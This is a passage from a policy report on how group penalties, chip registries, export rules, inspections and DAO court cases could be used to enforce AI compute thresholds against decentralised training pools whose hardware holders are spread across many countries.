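The left side is what the authority gains by punishing everyone. The authority punishes an offender whom an investigation might have missed, and it saves the cost of investigating. The right side is the harm from punishing more innocent people than an investigation would.

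Suppose one of the 1,000 holders in the imagined pool has sabotaged the model. Punishing the saboteur is worth $10 million to society, and an investigation would cost $1 million and have a 50% chance of success. The left side is then $6 million and the right side is 998.5 times k, so punishing the whole pool is better only if each wrongful punishment costs society less than about $6,000. In a group of ten, with the other figures unchanged, the limit would be about $706,000. Investigating ten people would probably be cheaper and more reliable, which would lower the limit, but it would still be far above the limit for 1,000.

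If k is zero, group punishment is always the better policy in this model. Miceli concludes that reluctance to punish the innocent is the main reason to investigate. He also considers punishing one member chosen by lot, much as Roman commanders executed one soldier in ten. If each punishment costs the same, punishing one person from a group of n produces only 1/n of the net benefit of punishing everyone, so whenever the lottery is worthwhile, punishing everyone is better. The Romans had a good reason to use a lottery anyway, because executing every soldier in each disgraced unit would soon have left the army short of men.

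Members may also hand over the offender. If they do so with probability q, the expected benefit of threatening the group becomes:

B − (1 − q)(n − 1)k

Group size affects q in two ways. In a large group, an offender can hide more easily and each member can leave the detective work to someone else. In a small group, the members may know who did it but protect him out of loyalty. Miceli infers that the threat probably works best on groups of moderate size that do not last long. A compute pool lasts only weeks or months, and its members may feel little loyalty to each other, but in a pool of 1,000 strangers probably only the coordinator could identify a saboteur.

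This model does not show whether group punishment deters, because B can also include revenge or compensation. Miceli's earlier model with Kathleen Segerson treated deterrence and retribution separately, and in it individual punishment worked better than group punishment when the goal was deterrence.

Dillbary and Miceli find an exception when the fine an authority can impose is limited. An offender compares his gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose the saboteur gains $50,000, and a court can collect no more from any holder than the $250,000 his hardware is worth. The chance of a fine must then exceed 20 percent to deter him. A government that did not know who was responsible could achieve this by fining more than 200 of the 1,000 holders at random, nearly all of them innocent. Dillbary and Miceli say they want to explain why officials punish groups, and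 they do not recommend doing so.

In this example, the saboteur's own act causes the fines, so he can avoid his share of the risk by not committing it. Members of a pool that has crossed a compute threshold are in a different position, because no single member caused the crossing.

### Why a fine on the total may change nothing

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed a similar problem in 1982. Suppose ten colleagues share their team's revenue equally. One of them could do extra work that would earn the team $100, but he would get only $10 of it. If he values the time and effort it takes at $30, he won't do it, and his colleagues will reason the same way. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) summarises Holmström's result that, under fairly general conditions, no way of sharing the money makes all the members choose the efficient amount of work if they are indifferent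 to risk and the scheme pays out exactly what the team earns.

Compensation for accidents has the same problem. Dillbary and Miceli point out that the victim cannot collect more than the total harm, so a member's expected share shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a $10 million loss, and a $20,000 safety test would remove the danger. The test would prevent an average loss of $1 million. But if 1,000 holders would share the loss equally, the test would save each of them only $1,000 on average, so none would pay for it alone. Criminal penalties do not shrink as the group grows, because each person serves their own sentence. Joint and several liability gives a rich member more reason to act, since the victim is likely to sue that member first.

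One solution to Holmström's problem is to drop the requirement that the members' payments add up to the value of the team's output. An employer can then set a target for the team and penalise every member heavily if the team misses it. When everyone else is doing just enough to meet the target, no member gains by slacking. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

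In 1988, Segerson applied this reasoning to pollution that a regulator can measure in a river but cannot trace to a particular farm. The regulator could fine every farm whenever total pollution exceeded a target. It could also tax every farm on the total. If each tonne causes $100 of damage, every additional tonne adds $100 to every farm's bill, whichever farm releases it. With ten farms, the regulator collects $1,000 for $100 of damage, but each farmer bears the full cost of his own pollution and so has the right incentive to reduce it.

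The fine on the total works badly for the imagined pool. Suppose taking part is worth $5,000 to each holder, and everyone who enrolled owes $15,000 if the run reaches 10^25 FLOP without permission, which is about an equal share of the maximum European fine for a small provider. The 1,000 holders together perform 2×10^25 FLOP, so 501 of them would have to leave to bring the total below 10^25. If a single holder leaves at the start, the total falls only to 1.998×10^25. He still owes $15,000 because he enrolled, and he has also given up $5,000, so he is better off staying.

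In another stable outcome, only 499 holders take part. Nobody else would want to join, because one more member would trigger the fine. But to get there from a pool of 1,000, 501 holders would have to leave at about the same time, each trusting the others to leave too.

The result changes if the fine applies only to those who are still members when the run reaches the threshold. A holder who leaves early then avoids the $15,000 fine and gives up only $5,000, so he should leave unless he expects enough of the others to leave first. Farmers along a river cannot leave this easily, which is why theories of pollution control usually assume the group is fixed. But exempting those who leave means that half the holders could do the first two weeks of training and escape the fine by leaving just before the run reached the threshold, while the other half took it past that point.

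Segerson's tax would also give a single holder a reason to leave. Suppose each enrolled holder owes $6,000 for every 2×10^22 operations (one holder's contribution) by which the total exceeds 10^25. A holder who leaves cuts his own bill by $6,000 and gives up only $5,000. But if all 1,000 stayed, each would owe $3 million, and together they would owe $3 billion, about 12 times the value of the pool's hardware. Enough holders would leave to avoid the tax if everyone calculated correctly, but if they misjudged each other, even those who had left would face ruin.

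A charge on each holder's own compute has the same effect on his decision without the enormous bills. At 30 cents per 10^18 operations, he would owe $6,000 for his own work and nothing for anyone else's. The regulator would need to know who contributed what, which Segerson's regulator did not. Some compute pools have this information because their software measures contributions to reward them.

A legislature could avoid burdening harmless projects by applying the charge only to runs that should have been registered but were not. Holders could then avoid the charge by checking the register before connecting their machines. A flat fee for joining an unregistered run would be simpler to collect but easier to avoid, since several holders could combine their machines under one account and pay once. A hobbyist would also pay as much as a firm with 400 chips.

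The table shows one holder's choice when the other 999 stay in the pool. It assumes that the run is unregistered and that the authorities are certain to collect.

| Penalty | He owes if he stays | He owes if he leaves | Effect of leaving, after giving up $5,000 | Total charged if all 1,000 stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 fine on everyone who enrolled | $15,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 worse off | $15 million |
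| $15,000 fine on remaining members only | $15,000 | nothing | $10,000 better off | $15 million |
| Segerson's tax on compute above 10^25 | $3,000,000 | $2,994,000 | $1,000 better off | $3 billion |
| $6,000 charge on joining, or on his own compute | $6,000 | nothing | $1,000 better off | $6 million |

If the authorities found only one holder in ten, the charge would have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh a $5,000 benefit. A coordinator controls the total, so a fine on the total gives it a direct reason to stay below the threshold.

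### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these schemes by paying volunteers to play games with the same structure. The results are mixed even on whether groups reach their targets. Nalbantian and Schotter concluded from an experiment on work teams that an employer needs costly monitoring, or competition between teams, to stop people slacking. John Spraggon based an experiment on theirs and reached a different conclusion. His thesis, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, tested four schemes, some with a fixed penalty for missing a target and others following Segerson. It showed that such schemes can bring a group's total to the target, even when the outcome is partly random, with experienced or inexperienced players.

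However, none of the four schemes ensured that individuals complied. Some players did what was best for the group and still received large fines because others had not. Spraggon's *Exogenous Targeting Instruments under Differing Information Conditions* reports the same pattern in several other experiments, in which groups reached the target although their members did not make the choices that were best for society. This may be good enough for a regulator who cares only about the total, but it is much less satisfactory for a holder who left the pool as the law intended and receives a bill anyway.

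Alpízar and colleagues compared fining everyone in a group with fining one member chosen at random. Their volunteers, 32 managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and 74 university students, played in pairs, and each player could reduce pollution by up to three units. The first unit cost a player 20 points, the second 40 and the third 60, while each unit was worth 50 to society, so the best result was for each player to cut two units. The pair received a subsidy based on their total reduction, but owed a fine of 34 if the total was below four units. In the first version, they split the subsidy and the fine equally. In the second, a random draw decided which player paid the whole fine, and the other player kept the whole subsidy.

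This game has two stable outcomes, much like the fine on the pool's total. Each player earns 74 points if both cut two units and 47 if both cut only one. In the second case, a player who cuts another unit on his own falls to 32. In theory, players should settle on one of these outcomes, and the better one is the natural choice. Between 33 and 68 percent of pairs, depending on the round, played as the theory predicts. That was more than chose any other combination, but well short of the predicted share. The incentive was also rather weak at the better outcome, where a player who cut one unit too few lost only 2 of 74 points.

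After controlling for the order in which students played the two versions, Alpízar and colleagues found no difference between fining both players and fining one at random. Levinson makes a similar claim about real groups whose members are loyal enough to share each other's losses. When managers missed the predicted outcome, they tended to reduce pollution too much, while students tended to reduce it too little. Most such experiments use students, so they may underestimate how cautiously a business would respond to a group fine.

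Fines performed worse in another experiment. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports that neither collective nor random fining produced the efficient outcome, and that players with experience of similar games reduced pollution even less. A combination of taxes and subsidies worked more often. This may be because each player's payment changed with every unit of pollution, whereas a fixed fine depends only on whether pollution exceeds a threshold.

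Chapkovski tested whether a group fine works better than an individual one. He divided 108 Columbia University students into groups of three, who played 15 rounds together without learning each other's identities. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and could put any number into a shared project, which paid every member half a token for each token invested. A computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the contributions. Under individual fines, any player who had put in 10 tokens or fewer lost 7. Under group fines, all three players lost 7 if any of them had put in too little. Half the participants could also pay to take tokens away from another member.

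| | Average contribution under individual fines | Average contribution under group fines |
|---|---|---|
| Members could not punish each other | 8.20 tokens | 8.06 tokens |
| Members could punish each other | 11.35 tokens | 10.03 tokens |

The difference in the first row is too small to mean anything. On Levinson's account, group fines should do best when members can discipline each other, but in the second row, where they could, group fines did significantly worse. A large majority of the students considered group fines unfair, and those who thought their rule unfair tended to contribute less. Chapkovski suggests that people lose the will to cooperate when fined for someone else's behaviour.

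The fines were small, though. Falling short of the requirement cost a player about 2.3 tokens on average, a third of the fine, while meeting it cost 5.5, because a player put in 11 and got back only half. A purely selfish player would have accepted the fine under either rule. The experiment shows that a weak group fine does not make people much more loyal or more willing to police each other, but it does not show how they would respond to a heavy one. The computer also checked everyone at no cost, so group punishment could not save on detection as it does in Miceli's model.

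Under group fines, men contributed about 15 tokens and women about 8 when members could punish each other. Only 27 people played that version, and Chapkovski had not set out to study the difference, so it may well be a coincidence.

He also describes an experiment by Fatas and colleagues with a better result. If a group's average contribution was too low, the experimenters excluded one member at random from the shared earnings. Players considered this unfair, but it made them cooperate considerably more. The chance of an exclusion rose with the number of people who broke the rule, so each player's own choice affected the risk. The fine on the imagined pool's total does not give members that influence over their risk.

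### Evidence from lending groups

Trials of group lending involved larger sums and lasted for years. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran two with a bank in the Philippines that made borrowers responsible for each other's loans. The first covered 169 lending centres, and the bank cancelled joint liability at some of them, chosen at random. Three years later, defaults at those centres had not increased, and they had attracted more borrowers than the others. In the second, the bank offered joint liability in some new villages and individual liability in others, and again found no difference in defaults. Borrowers met every week under both systems, so they may have felt some pressure to repay in front of their neighbours even without joint liability.

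Orazio Attanasio and colleagues studied 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages, where a lender offered group loans, individual loans or no loans. The women repaid both kinds of loan equally well. Group loans increased household food consumption and the number of women running businesses, while individual loans had no clear effect on either. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that joint liability may have discouraged borrowers from spending the money outside their businesses. Neither study found that joint liability improved repayment, the outcome lenders most wanted from it.

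### How similar are strangers online?

Like the laboratory volunteers, members of a pool don't know the names of the people they deal with. The villagers are a poor match because they lived near each other, as members of a tithing did, and could shame a neighbour or refuse to help him later. If joint liability added little to repayment in villages, where monitoring was easy, it would probably add even less among strangers.

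Size is another difference. A careful member of a three-person group can reasonably hope to avoid a group fine. If each member follows the rules 99 percent of the time, all three do so 97 percent of the time. In a pool of 1,000 members, the chance that everyone follows the rules is about 1 in 23,000. Chapkovski points out that in a large enough group, following the rules no longer protects anyone from a penalty that one violation can trigger.

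The volunteers also played for small sums. Chapkovski's students earned about $22 on average, whereas a holder in the imagined pool owns hardware worth $250,000. Holders with that much to lose may take a group penalty more seriously. Many would also be businesses, so the coffee managers may be a better guide to their behaviour than the students.

Holders may stay out of a pool, however. The volunteers had to remain in their groups for the whole experiment, but a holder can refuse to join a pool or leave it. Alpízar and colleagues note that if firms dislike risk, different penalties could change how many remain in an industry. A heavy group penalty might deter holders from joining but do little to make the remaining members careful. Firms with valuable property would probably leave first, while holders that no court could reach or that owned nothing worth taking would have less reason to go.

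### Silence, collusion and innocent members

Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, argues that group liability can backfire. It may weaken members' reasons to monitor each other and take precautions, and people who know the culprit may keep quiet, lie, or agree with others on a lie. His examples include surgical teams held jointly liable for a sponge left inside a patient, and whole families evicted because of one person's drug activity.

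In the case of the sabotaged model, the saboteur could bribe a witness to stay silent. Suppose he would owe the full $10 million loss if someone named him, but all 1,000 holders would share it equally if nobody did. A witness would save $10,000 by naming him, while he would save $9.99 million if the witness stayed silent. He could offer the witness $100,000 and still be $9.89 million better off. In a group of ten, the witness would save $1 million by naming him, so the bribe would have to exceed that. If the saboteur had no money, the witness might gain nothing by naming him, because the other holders could still have to cover the loss.

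The legal scholar Saul Levmore considered threatening the group with a penalty larger than the harm. In Miceli's example, the victim has lost $500 and each person in the room owes $600 unless the culprit comes forward. The culprit then saves $100 by confessing, and the others have even more reason to name him. In a large group, the threat is hard to believe. To give the saboteur the same kind of incentive, a court might have to threaten each of the 1,000 holders with $10.5 million, or $10.5 billion in total, about 42 times the value of their hardware. Levmore recognised that an offender might not expect society to carry out such disproportionate punishments.

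Harsh penalties can also unite a group. Miceli mentions research on gangs by Akerlof and Yellen, who stress how much the police depend on local people's cooperation and suggest that group punishments can create a feeling of "us versus them". Some people join decentralised training projects because they distrust large companies and governments, and they might react the same way.

A company in charge of others may decide that it is safer not to monitor them. Jennifer Arlen made this point about corporations, which sometimes avoid policing their employees because an investigation could uncover crimes the company would have to pay for. Similarly, a coordinator who would be liable for whatever his records revealed might stop keeping them. Legislators could make record-keeping a separate duty, but the penalty for missing records would have to be larger than the liability the coordinator expected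 to avoid by not having them.

Dillbary believes some of these faults can be corrected, and he offers a proposal that would remove the need to identify the culprit. Supporters of group liability can also answer part of his criticism by choosing their cases more carefully. Members' silence matters most when several of them know who did it, as in an operating theatre, and few members of an open pool would know anything worth hiding. But members who know nothing cannot help the authorities either, and Levinson's main reason for making group members liable was to get their help.

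The harm to innocent members is a harder objection to answer. Levinson defends punishing them on the grounds that they are well placed to prevent the offence, which is convincing only if they are. Miceli observes that modern group penalties survive mostly where people consider every member partly to blame, or where the payment works like an insurance premium. Dillbary and Miceli add that officials often ignore or underestimate how much a penalty harms innocent people, especially members of minorities. In Miceli's model, such officials set k too low and so punish groups too often.

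A charge for joining an unregistered run avoids most of these difficulties because holders pay only for their own violations, and no witness has to come forward. The charge would not deter a saboteur in a properly registered run, and his victim would still have to identify him or sue someone else.

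## Can regulators find the holders and prove that they took part?

A charge for joining an unregistered run deters nobody if the authorities cannot tell who joined. They have to find the hardware, show that it worked on the run, and connect it to a named person who knew what the run was. Suppose a university laboratory lent eight H100s to the imagined pool. A sales record would show that the university owns the chips, but not whether they were training the pool's model in March or simulating proteins. A complete log of the chips' work would show that, but not whether the head of the laboratory had approved the loan or a student had installed the software to earn rewards.

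How much the authorities must prove depends on the rule. A flat charge on the owner of any participating machine requires only the first two steps and the owner's name. Liability for knowingly helping a wrongful plan also requires evidence of what the owner knew. Most available methods come from efforts to stop chip smuggling or catch a single large developer that is hiding, and they are much better at finding hardware than at the other two tasks.

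### Finding the hardware

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip from the factory until it is scrapped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman of MIRI, recommends a registry that would require owners to report possessing, transferring and decommissioning chips. This is still a proposal, though some governments are taking steps towards one. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their electricity use and imports of graphics processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

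A registry limited to data-centre chips would burden few people, but it would miss a pool built from gaming cards. Adding those cards would put the names of ordinary gamers in a government database. The registry would also omit chips already in use until their owners declared them.

Location verification checks where a chip is after the sale. A server in a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building. Rahman notes that current chips lack this mechanism, and that owners can add it later only if the chip already has suitable firmware.

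Nvidia offers a partial substitute in software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool collects operating data from each server and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. It works on Nvidia's three most recent generations of data-centre chips, and on the newer two it can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine.

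TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 chips covered so far. Nvidia has not announced when its requirement for foreign neoclouds will take effect or exactly how auditors will check locations. The article also notes that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. The requirement would not apply to a holder who keeps eight chips in an office, because he is not a neocloud.

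### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make checks of this kind compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits where the buyer said the chips would go.

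The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' requests to confirm his account. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers, which suggests that at least some form of tracking is feasible.

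The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had already put it in its version of the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to vote on that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

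The Act would do little to expose the imagined pool if its members were American. It covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so a thousand holders in the United States would have nothing to report. For chips abroad, regulators would learn whether a chip had gone to a forbidden country, but not what it was computing.

### MIRI's memory limit

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents originally applied only to computing speed. In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit. A cluster now also counts if its chips' high-speed memory totals more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

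A site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the old limit and still train a larger model than 16 H100s could. Under the new limit, someone hiding a run would have to train smaller models or divide one model among several sites, and both waste compute.

MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a model as large as those of the leading companies and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper also finds that five times as many sites are needed, but it puts the extra cost at about 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The two cost estimates may differ because they are for models of different sizes. Both analyses depend on a simulator that extrapolates well beyond any published experiment, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rahman's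 paper also finds, more generally, that sites each below every proposed monitoring threshold could together train a model above every existing training threshold.

The memory limit would not make any member of the imagined pool register sooner, because eight H100s have 640 gigabytes, half the limit. This is partly deliberate, since Rahman wanted ordinary research workstations and eight-chip servers to stay exempt. The limit hinders an organisation that runs many hidden sites, because each extra site needs equipment, premises and staff, but a pool whose members each own one small machine already has the sites and the people.

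### Linking a machine to a run

Cloud companies hold some of the best evidence of what chips were doing, because they need it to bill customers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic among the data they already collect, and considers this form of monitoring ready for use. Heim and colleagues think providers could use such data to estimate how much compute a customer used and judge whether the work was AI training, without reading the customer's code. Providers could not tell what data the model was trained on or whether the developer had run a safety test.

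Software can distinguish training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to research that Ansari cites. But when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags may not be training. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when a run spans several providers, and that nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Even a correct flag would not show which training run the job belonged to.

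Providers could also add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at a set fraction of a training threshold. At the speed assumed for the imagined pool, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours. A holder who rented eight H100s for 29 days would use 5,568 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of that total. Sharing records would help providers detect compute structuring by a single customer, but it would not expose a pool of separate customers unless the records also showed that their machines were working together. Holders who own their hardware, as those in the imagined pool do, would not appear in any cloud company's records.

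Meters on the chips could cover privately owned machines. H100s already have counters that track operations and network traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A tamper-resistant version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. It might occupy less than 1 percent of the chip, so it would add little to the cost of the hardware. Owners might object more to a device that recorded how they used their property. A count of operations could prove that a chip had joined a pool only if the meter also recorded which run they belonged to.

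### What a pool's own records can prove

The pool's records could be much better evidence, because the pool needs a way to decide which contributions to accept. If members sign each contribution with a private digital key, the signature shows that whoever held the key sent that contribution to that run. If the pool pays rewards, its ledger may show how often an account contributed and how much it earned. A prosecutor with both records could probably prove that a particular account took part for 20 of the 29 days.

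Neither a key nor an account that receives rewards necessarily identifies a legal person. A key can pass from one owner to another, as the registration numbers in Covenant-72B could. Two people may share a key, or a thief might use it. The account may belong to a company whose real owner is unknown. Internet addresses have similar limits, which file-sharing and botnet cases have tested.

Investigators may still be able to identify the account's holder. Suppose the ledger shows that an account earned rewards throughout the run and sent them to a cryptocurrency exchange that verifies its customers. A court could order the exchange to name the customer, and a supplier's invoice could show that the same person had bought eight H100s. Together, this evidence would make a fairly strong case. If the holder never cashed out the rewards, or used an exchange that ignored the order, the case would depend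 on the coordinator's records.

Pools vary widely in how well their records identify contributors. Pluralis Research could use its admission records to match a contribution to a machine, but not always to the machine's owner. In INTELLECT-1's published list of sponsors, investigators would often find only an online handle. A court can order a coordinator to hand over whatever records it kept. If a pool has no coordinator, its members may hold copies of the ledger, but contributors may never have been asked for their names.

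### Short-notice inspections

An inspector may find the pool's software, its keys and a log of its work on a machine. Rahman argues that evidence from one site can expose others, and cites nuclear arms control, in which the United States and Russia carried out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. No comparable system exists for AI chips. At 18 a year, visiting all 1,000 members of the imagined pool would take more than 55 years, so inspectors would need good reasons for choosing a site. They would need to act quickly, since the run lasts only 29 days and an owner can erase the machine afterwards.

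Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits might let owners move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. But a surprise visit is a serious intrusion when the chips are in someone's home, and in many countries the inspector would first need a warrant.

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It has stronger methods for clusters that owners have declared. *Article VII* provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network use. The treaty's inspection agency could also rerun a declared piece of work at its own facility and compare the results. This comes closest to proving what a chip did, but the agency can't do it for an undeclared machine because it has no declared work to rerun.

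### Connecting the machine to a person who knew

Customer checks identify who is renting hardware. A provider would ask for the customer's identity, the people who own or run the customer's business, and the purpose of the work. Biden's revoked order would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers using very large amounts of compute. That threshold would spare ordinary users the paperwork, but it would also exempt every member of the imagined pool.

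Since 19 November 2026, the United States has expected similar checks under a rule on foreign access to AI chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to computing capacity above a limit equal to about 750 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

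The imagined pool has more than ten times that capacity, while each holder has about a hundredth of it. If the pool were training a model for a Chinese company, the government could argue that the machines formed linked data centres. It is less clear that a server in a laboratory is a data centre at all. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau previously told companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations.

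The rule deals usefully with deliberate ignorance. Suppliers should keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the refusal is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states more bluntly that the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use.

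A similar presumption could apply to a coordinator who admitted machines without asking who owned them. It would be harsher on a holder, who may have no staff to make enquiries, unless he could quickly check a public register of authorised runs. Without such a presumption, regulators would have to rely on the pool's announcements, the terms the holder accepted and any messages he exchanged with the organisers to show what he knew.

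Financial records can also connect a person to a machine. Rahman expects investigators to notice when a private organisation spends hundreds of millions of dollars on undisclosed hardware, and suggests auditing suspected organisations. But a single $250,000 purchase would look like an ordinary business expense, and the holder may have made it years before the pool existed. Bank records are therefore more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one. This use adds little burden on other customers, because banks already keep such records.

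### Rewards for insiders

Insiders can supply evidence that technical records usually lack, such as a message in which the coordinator told members that the run had no permit. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected if their original information about illegal chip exports led to a successful case. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also provide confidentiality, ban retaliation by employers and require investigations of credible reports to begin within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill in 2026, but it still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

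The bill would not reward someone for reporting an unregistered training run that involved no illegal export. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for such reports. If it used the bill's percentages, someone who exposed the whole imagined pool of 1,000 holders, each charged $6,000, could earn between $600,000 and $1.8 million. Reporting a single holder would earn between $600 and $1,800, which is hardly enough to justify a dispute with a colleague. Rewards would therefore encourage reports about whole runs, most likely from someone who worked for the coordinator.

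Rewarding informants would place very little burden on ordinary users, apart from the risk of false accusations. But an open pool may have few insiders to reward, because each independent holder looks after his own machine and may be the only person who knows that it has joined. An organisation with hundreds of hidden sites, by contrast, needs many technicians, any of whom could report it.

### Which methods look most promising?

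Rahman rated six measures by how well they would work against governments and against everyone else, and by how much they would burden people who were not training models this way.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
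| 1,280 GB memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and they assume a well-funded developer who is trying to hide. If an open pool announces its run, regulators can skip much of the search and begin with the pool's coordinator and ledger. The memory limit then matters less, because the members' machines are too small to reach it. A registry is still useful, mainly for matching a chip's serial number to its owner, but only if it includes owners with as few as eight chips.

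## How have authorities enforced rules against dispersed, cross-border networks?

Even with a list of a pool's members, authorities still have to make people in many countries pay, stop or hand over evidence, and some will ignore them. Courts and police have already faced this problem with networks whose members supply money, bandwidth or machines from all over the world.

### Blockchain organisations

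A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs a project through software on a blockchain. People who hold its tokens can usually vote on how the software works and how the group spends its money. Many DAOs have never registered as companies, and a compute pool that nobody organises probably wouldn't register either.

The company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money until August 2021, when its founders transferred control to the token holders of Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that the founders hoped to escape regulation this way. In 2022 it sued the DAO for offering trades outside a registered exchange, acting as an unregistered broker and failing to check customers' identities.

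The DAO had no office to receive court papers. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* reports that the CFTC served them through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Judge William Orrick accepted this method and found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that others can sue even though it is not a company. The CFTC defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted on how to run the software, which excluded those who never voted.

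In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), nobody appeared for the DAO, and Judge Orrick concluded that it had stayed away on purpose. He entered a default judgment and imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also ordered the DAO's website taken down, which he thought might be the only way to make his ban on further violations effective. According to the CFTC (2023), the order extended to companies that hosted the website or registered its domain name.

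It is unclear whether anyone ever paid the penalty. The judgment was against the DAO and did not require any named token holder to pay. Blockworks reports that the founders paid $250,000 to settle charges about the period when their company ran the software. The software was on the Ethereum blockchain, so closing the website did not delete it.

Customers brought their own case over the same software after a phishing attack in which thieves stole cryptocurrency worth $55 million, according to National Law Review's *Court Finds FAC Adequately Pled DAO Was A Partnership Under California Law*. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, 19 customers sued the founders, their companies and two other firms as members of a partnership. In March 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California allowed the main claim to continue. Proskauer explains that people who held the DAO's governance tokens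 could therefore be jointly and severally liable for its negligence. But Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against reading too much into the decision, because at that stage a judge must assume that the claimants' allegations are true.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* began with a much smaller loss. Andrew Samuels bought tokens issued by Lido, a DAO that helps people earn rewards on their cryptocurrency, and sold them for less about a month later. He claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2025) and sued the DAO and four venture capital firms that had invested in it. A company named Dolphin CL appeared in court "with respect to" Lido, an odd position that left the DAO's own legal status unresolved.

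In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria decided that Samuels had alleged enough to sue Lido as a partnership, along with three of the four investors named in the suit. One of the three, Andreessen Horowitz, had announced that it would take part in governing the DAO. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) reports that Chhabria dismissed the fourth investor because Samuels did not allege that it had taken part. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* notes that the judge was unsure exactly who the partners were. According to DL News, a lawyer for Andreessen Horowitz complained that merely posting in a forum could now make someone liable, but the judge did not rule that. Neither this ruling nor the one in *Sarcuni* awarded any money.

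The three cases define membership differently. In *Ooki*, members were people who had voted, and in *Lido*, membership depended on taking part in governance. Winston & Strawn read *Sarcuni* more broadly, to mean that all of a DAO's token holders can be partners. Under the narrower tests, someone who only connects a machine to a compute pool probably isn't a member, while a firm that votes on the training plan may well be. Covenant-72B's developers chose the training settings themselves, so most of its contributors would resemble the investor Judge Chhabria dismissed from *Lido*.

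### BitTorrent swarms

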